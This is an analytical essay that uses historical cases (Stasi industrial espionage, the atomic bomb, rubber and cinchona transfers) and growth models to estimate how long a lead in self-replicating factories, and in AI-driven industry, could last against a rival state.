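ΔG = βI + γP + δG + sector effect + year effect + error

G is the logarithm of West German total factor productivity divided by East German total factor productivity in a sector, and ΔG is its change over the next three years. I is the number of recent spy reports relative to the sector's output. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, a proxy for research. If spying helped East Germany catch up, β, the coefficient on I, should be negative. The draft's main estimate was −0.049, and a one standard deviation increase in spying narrowed the gap by about 7 per cent.

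The Stasi chose where to spy, so its spying would look more useful than it was if it concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson made a second estimate using only the variation from informants already in place in 1970, and a third using informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both gave larger effects than the original estimate. The same reports had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received them.

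The published paper estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent from espionage. The 2017 draft estimated a gain of only about 6 per cent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

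Even if the larger figure is right, most of the gap remained. By the draft's measure, West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East Germany's in 1989. About two-thirds of the reports concerned computers and electronics, yet the gap in that sector widened from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. Without the spying, it would have reached about 562 per cent.

Stolen information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could use what they received. The Gillis likewise concede that stolen data helps most when a country can almost build the weapon already. Most of the benefit also came from a small number of reports. The Stasi gave its "very valuable" rating to only 2.8 per cent of the reports it assessed.

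Spying partly replaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. In the draft's simulation, East Germany would have done more research without spying, but this would have made up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity. In the short run, spying therefore raised productivity more than the research it replaced would have. This assumes that patents are a fair measure of research, which is doubtful in a planned economy.

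Spying helped East Germany less as the technology became harder. East German engineers had successfully copied the IBM 360, an American mainframe computer of the 1960s. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and by September 1988 informants had delivered both. But in a *Science* article reposted by OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis calls the computing effort a fiasco and argues that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research. Meyersson says in the same article that spying is a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

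More recent American evidence also suggests that a theft can hurt the victim more than it helps the thief. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly disclosed incidents, and China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. The targeted firms' revenues and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, but failed thefts did not have this effect. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60 per cent over a decade, while Chinese exports showed no net gain. China could still have gained by making for itself what it had previously imported, which export figures would not show.

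### How much the leader could control

A country with a monopoly can control its secrecy, its rules on workers and its exports, but not how badly a rival wants the technology, where the rival is, what natural resources it has or how much its scientists can discover through experiments. Physicists in any country could study nuclear fission by experiment, but rivals could learn almost nothing about the ingredients of porcelain by examining a finished bowl.

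The atomic bomb is the only case with reasonable estimates of how much longer a monopoly would have lasted with better secrecy. If the Soviet Union had received no secret information, the American monopoly would probably have lasted sixteen months to a little over three years longer, an increase of a third to four-fifths. Tighter control of uranium might have added up to a year, though the two delays would have overlapped.

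Rules on workers often failed to stop governments and entrepreneurs who set out to recruit them. Colbert and Du Paquier each succeeded in about two years, and Slater offered his own services. The rules may have worked better against less determined rivals, but failed recruitment attempts are much less likely to appear in the records.

The rival's late start made a far larger difference. It accounts for about twenty of the 33 years between the first American and Chinese stealth aircraft, and for most of the 1,100 years before Europe had porcelain. I think the measures under the leader's control usually delayed a rival that was already trying by between a few months and three years. EUV may prove an exception, because ASML's most important suppliers are in countries that have also restricted sales to China.

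Export bans can also shorten a monopoly by giving a customer a reason to become a rival. Glitz and Meyersson describe East German industrial espionage as largely a response to the Western trade embargo, and the controls on EUV machines probably made China's effort to build them more urgent. Japan and the United States, which can buy the machines, have shown little interest in making their own. A leader may therefore protect its monopoly better by selling the product than by banning exports, although it then gives up whatever military advantage it hoped to gain from a ban.

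## How long a lead in self-replicating machines could last

Secrecy, emigration laws and export bans seem to have delayed determined rivals by about three years at most. A leader in self-replicating machines, or replicators, could use those years to multiply its factories. Nobody has built such a machine, so every performance figure comes from a design or a model.

### Designs for self-replicating factories

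In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's proceedings, describes how the factory would dig up lunar soil, extract materials, make parts and assemble them into more machinery. It could enlarge itself, make other products or build a complete second factory.

The mathematician John von Neumann described an imaginary machine that could copy itself. It follows a tape of instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape never has to describe itself. This answered an objection to self-copying machines. Some people had argued that such a machine was impossible because it would need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description,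 and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine picks its parts out of a "sea" of spares, but a lunar factory would have to make them.

Engineers say a self-replicating system has closure if it can make everything it needs to copy itself. Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as the system grows. If a 100-tonne factory could make 95 per cent of the mass of each copy and imported the rest from Earth, ten doublings would bring it to 102,400 tonnes and require about 5,100 tonnes of imported parts.

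*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the NASA team aimed for complete closure in materials and parts. Once set up, the seed would be 120 metres across, use 1.7 megawatts of power and take a year to copy itself. After ten years it could have grown a thousandfold. However, the team assumed the seed's mass and its one-year copying time, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. The team also allowed only 7 tonnes for the plant that would make computer chips, a small fraction of the weight of one EUV machine, so a lunar factory on this scale would have to use much cruder chips.

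A later plan, first published in 2013, would start by sending less equipment to the Moon, about 8 tonnes, including 3D printers and remote-controlled robots (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). These machines could not copy themselves, but they would build a cruder and heavier second generation out of lunar materials. Each later generation would make more of its own parts, and Earth would supply the chips until the Moon had its own lithography machines.

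In their model, lunar industry becomes independent of Earth after about 20 years. Landing 12 tonnes over that time produces 156 tonnes of machinery, and landing 41 tonnes produces up to 40,000 tonnes. The result depends heavily on how fast the printers work. The main case assumes each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two.

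Metzger and colleagues then assume that the independent industry triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. They conclude that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead in industrial power" over any nation that followed.

### What a head start is worth

The arithmetic behind that claim is simple. Suppose the leader and the rival each start with one factory, and each side's stock doubles every D years. The rival starts L years after the leader. When the leader has been going for t years, it has 2^(t/D) factories and the rival has 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives

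leader's stock ÷ rival's stock = 2^(L/D)

The time t has cancelled out, so the ratio stays the same for as long as both sides keep growing at this rate.

| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | about 1.7 to 1 |
| 30 years | about 1 billion to 1 | about 33,000 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

A lead measured in years means little unless the doubling time is known. A thirty-year lead in machines that double every five years is worth as much as a six-year lead in machines that double every year, because each is six doublings.

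Copying ends the leader's monopoly but does not change the ratio of its factories to the rival's if both double at the same rate. With a four-year lead and a one-year doubling time, the leader has 16 factories when the rival gets its first. Ten years later the leader has 16,384 and the rival has 1,024, so the gap has grown from 15 factories to more than 15,000.

The lead lasts forever only if both sides start with the same number of factories, grow at the same rate, never run short of resources and never attack each other.

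A rich rival could make up for a late start by landing more seed factories at once. It would need 16 to cancel a ratio of 16 to 1. Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching one 100-tonne lunar seed to low Earth orbit would have cost $4 billion at the prices of the time, so launching 16 would have cost $64 billion, plus the cost of the journey from orbit to the Moon. A superpower could pay that, but no country could land the 33,000 seeds needed to cancel a ratio of 33,000 to 1.

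A rival could also grow faster. If the leader's stock doubles every two years and the rival's every eighteen months, the rival makes up a four-year head start in 12 years. But the leader's growth may speed up instead. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, expect robots to become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. They think the growth rate would double with every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

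Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. A four-year head start then gives the leader five doublings instead of four, and a lead of 32 to 1. A rival that copied the leader's original machine would keep falling further behind, because the leader's newer machines would double in six months or less. To stop the ratio from growing, the rival would have to copy the latest model.

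Growth must eventually run into limits. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion human-sized robots. That is about 30 doublings from the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had built by 2025. If both sides drew on the same resources until they ran out, a leader with a 16-to-1 advantage would end up with 94 per cent of them. If each side instead kept to its own territory of equal size, a rival four years behind would draw level four years after the leader had filled its territory.

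Either side could also change the ratio by force. A leader with 16 times as many factories might destroy the rival's first one, and a rival might attack the leader's seed before it had multiplied.

### Rubber and cinchona

The closest precedents for a captured self-replicating machine are living things that people carried off and bred elsewhere, such as the silkworm eggs that reached Byzantium. Rubber is better documented. In 1876 the Englishman Henry Wickham brought 70,000 seeds of the Brazilian rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, to Kew Gardens in London, which had promised him £10 per thousand. Fewer than 3,000 germinated. That August nearly 2,000 seedlings went to Sri Lanka, according to Oxford University Herbaria.

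Brazil was hardly guarding its rubber trees, but popular accounts call Wickham's removal of the seeds a theft. The University of Edinburgh's *Bio-Pirate! Henry Wickham’s Audacious Brazilian Rubber Removal* (2013) notes that Brazilian law did not stop anyone from exporting the seeds, though Wickham may have misdescribed his cargo. European Rubber Journal's *ERJ archives 1982* (2015) adds that he asked Brazilian customs for help and got priority clearance.

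The British then made little use of the trees for more than twenty years. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, a British trade study, explains that planters did not generally recognise *Hevea* as the best rubber tree until 1890 and planted it only sporadically until 1900. Then the motor car created a huge demand for tyres. Historians usually put the output of Asian plantations at about 4 tons of rubber in 1900 and about 8,000 in 1910, and say it overtook Brazil's in about 1913.

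Brazil's rubber exports kept growing while it lost its dominance, from 8,679 tons in 1880 to 38,200 in 1910, according to Lock's *The Trade In Wild Rubber*. But they grew by only about a third between 1901 and 1910, while Asian output doubled roughly once a year from a tiny base. Brazil had far more rubber trees than Asia in 1876 but could not easily multiply them. Brazilians mostly tapped wild trees scattered through the forest, and a fungal disease ruined attempts to grow them close together.

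Cinchona, an Andean tree whose bark contains the malaria drug quinine, came first. The British official Clements Markham organised its transfer to India in about 1860. *Sir Clements Markham Proposes Plantations* reports that cinchona's success there led him to take up rubber ten years later. The other cinchona dates in the table are approximate and come from general histories.

| Crop | Taken from South America | First commercial output in Asia | Asia overtakes South America | Years to first output | Years to overtaking |
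|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinchona | about 1860 | late 1860s | 1880s | 7–9 | 20–30 |
| Rubber | 1876 | about 1900 | about 1913 | 24 | 37 |

Much of the rubber delay came from weak demand and uncertainty about which tree to plant, so a keen rival might have been faster. But a leader in self-replicating machines could be harder to overtake than the South Americans, who were not multiplying their trees as fast as the planters in Asia. That leader would have started multiplying its machines before any rival.

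Cinchona also shows that a rival's success can depend on which stock it gets. Many of the early trees in Asia yielded little quinine. The Dutch came to dominate the trade from Java after buying seeds of a much richer variety in 1865. Likewise, an early replicator captured by a rival might copy itself too slowly to be worth multiplying.

### What a rival could capture

Stealing one replicator with complete closure could give a rival the whole supply chain, because the replicator would come with the equipment to make every one of its parts, including its chips. By contrast, Chinese engineers can take an ASML machine apart and still be unable to make the Zeiss mirrors inside it. The replicator would also be almost as easy to use as a seed, which needs only soil, water and sunlight to grow.

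The rival would also have plenty of warning, since nobody can hide a series of launches to the Moon. If both countries needed 20 years to develop a replicator and the rival began three years after the leader, the lead would be three years. Metzger and colleagues' plan requires a growing workforce on Earth to operate the robots remotely in the early years. Each operator would know something useful, and a rival could try to hire them, as China hired engineers from ASML.

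Cost would probably not stop a large state from building such machines. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a lunar outpost and developing the hardware would together take less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station countries. Persuading anyone to pay before the technology works may be harder. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication*, a Canadian economic study, predicts that self-replicating machines will have difficulty attracting investment. A rival might therefore wait until the leader had succeeded, as Stalin gave the bomb priority only after Hiroshima.

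On the other hand, the leader could build a machine that wouldn't work for whoever captured it. Freitas and Merkle point out that the NASA design did not need to contain all the information required to copy itself, because people on Earth could send the factory its instructions. Anyone who seized such a factory would have von Neumann's builder without the tape that holds its instructions. They could study the machines and write their own instructions, but that might take years.

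The leader could also hold back the chips, though this would slow its own growth. Metzger and colleagues found that if a lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips sent from Earth would grow exponentially with the industry and become too expensive within a few decades. Withholding instructions would be a cheaper way to protect the lead, because they cost almost nothing to send.

One missing part can also stop a rival's machines from replicating. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that most robot components are not in short supply, but high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limit the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. A leader that controlled such a part could sell complete robots abroad and still keep its monopoly on self-replicating machines.

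Distance would also help a leader whose factory was on the Moon. A rival can buy a used lithography machine through a middleman, but it would need its own spacecraft to take a lunar factory, and the leader would probably see the spacecraft coming. A replicator on Earth would be much easier to steal.

A lead could therefore be very short if rivals could obtain a complete machine, and much longer if the machine depended on instructions or parts that only the leader could supply.

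### Would AI help the rival or the leader more?

Advanced AI could help a rival's engineers understand stolen designs and could substitute for experts the rival cannot hire. It could also help the leader's factories multiply faster. The ratio of the leader's capacity to the rival's depends on the lead divided by the doubling time, so AI lowers that ratio only if it shortens the time needed to copy the machines by a larger factor than it shortens the doubling time.

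Suppose that without AI the lead would last 20 years and the leader's stock of machines would double every five. The stock would double four times during the lead, giving the leader a 16-to-1 advantage. If AI cuts the lead to four years and the doubling time to one, the ratio is still 16 to 1. If the doubling time falls to one year but the lead falls only to five, the ratio rises to 32 to 1, even though the rival gets the technology 15 years sooner than it would without AI.

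Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of their methods starts with American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Their note has "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They then shorten the estimate because AI should make the factories more productive.

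The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. But companies would also have to build new factories, and building them very quickly is expensive, so this method also gives roughly a year. Elsewhere the same note gives the figure as "a few years", which suggests how uncertain it is.

The physicist Damon Binder reaches a similar estimate in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. He finds an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, which is a fair criticism of all these estimates.

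Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI. If AI cut that to one year, it would also have to make copying three times as fast to keep the ratio of copying time to doubling time from rising. A 13-year project like China's J-20 would have to take a little over four years. That seems possible, but AI can't remove all the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar say a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and a rival would then have to test and correct what the factory made.

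The leader may also have better AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two groups of countries competing in artificial general intelligence. The model is about AI rather than replicators, but it shows how a lead can shrink or grow instead of staying constant. In its simplest form, x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale:

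dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

The constants a and d are usually negative, because rivals learn from the leader and catch up. The constant b measures how much using AI helps to improve it, and c measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use. If a and d are both negative, the lead shrinks toward zero when ad is greater than bc and grows when ad is less than bc.

Sytsma gives −0.14 as an example of a, which by itself would halve the quality gap every five years. If d is also −0.14, the lead grows when b and c both exceed 0.14. If the logarithm of the ratio of factories shrank at the same rate, with no feedback to widen the lead, a lead of 16 to 1 would fall to 4 to 1 after five years and 2 to 1 after ten.

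Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of between 3 and 24 months. The lead eventually faded in only about 20 per cent of them. In many of the others, the leader's income reached 100 times the rival's within 20 years. About 96 per cent of these cases included AI that sped up its own improvement, and those took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. Where investment responded quickly, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap with a three-month head start, and 62 per cent did with a two-year one.

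The simulations show that a short lead could become permanent, but these percentages don't measure how likely that is. There is no evidence yet for the values of b and c, so Sytsma let each vary from 0 to 1, a range in which the lead usually grows. Sytsma's range for a also let AI speed up its own improvement in about five runs out of eight.

Sytsma's results also suggest that a rival should act early. Sytsma tested what happened if the rival began restricting the leader's access to hardware and supplies once the leader's income reached five times the rival's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it.

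Matching the leader's technology may not be enough to catch up either. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient models narrowed the gap with American ones. Such gains do not give a country more data centres or make its companies use AI more widely. Similarly, a country that learned to build a replicator would still have only one while the leader had many.

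But the country that leads in AI may not lead in factories. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. Such a state could start with more factories, or double them faster because it faces fewer obstacles to building, and either would reduce the AI leader's advantage.

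AI would probably shorten the lead in years. I doubt it would reduce the ratio, because the leader could start using AI to multiply its factories before the rival had anything to multiply.

### A conditional estimate

I think a lead in self-replicating machines would last about three to ten years, measured from when the leader first builds a machine that can copy itself without imported parts to when a rival does. This is a judgement, not a statistical forecast, because no such machine exists and the historical cases are few and very different.

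The estimate assumes that the rival is a large state with advanced industry and its own space programme, and that it starts in earnest before the leader succeeds or within about a year after. It also assumes that the rival gets some of the leader's people or designs, that both sides have similar AI, and that neither attacks the other. The lower end is slightly shorter than the Soviet Union's four-year lag with the bomb, and the upper end is a few years shorter than China's 13-year lag with the J-20, because this rival could start earlier.

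If the machines doubled every one to two years, a three-year lead would give the leader about 3 to 8 times as many machines as its rival, and a ten-year lead would give it about 32 to 1,000 times as many. If AI did most of the engineering on both sides, the lead might shrink to between one and four years, though the doubling time would probably shrink too. If the rival waited, as China did with stealth, or could not get one essential part, the lead could last 20 years or more.
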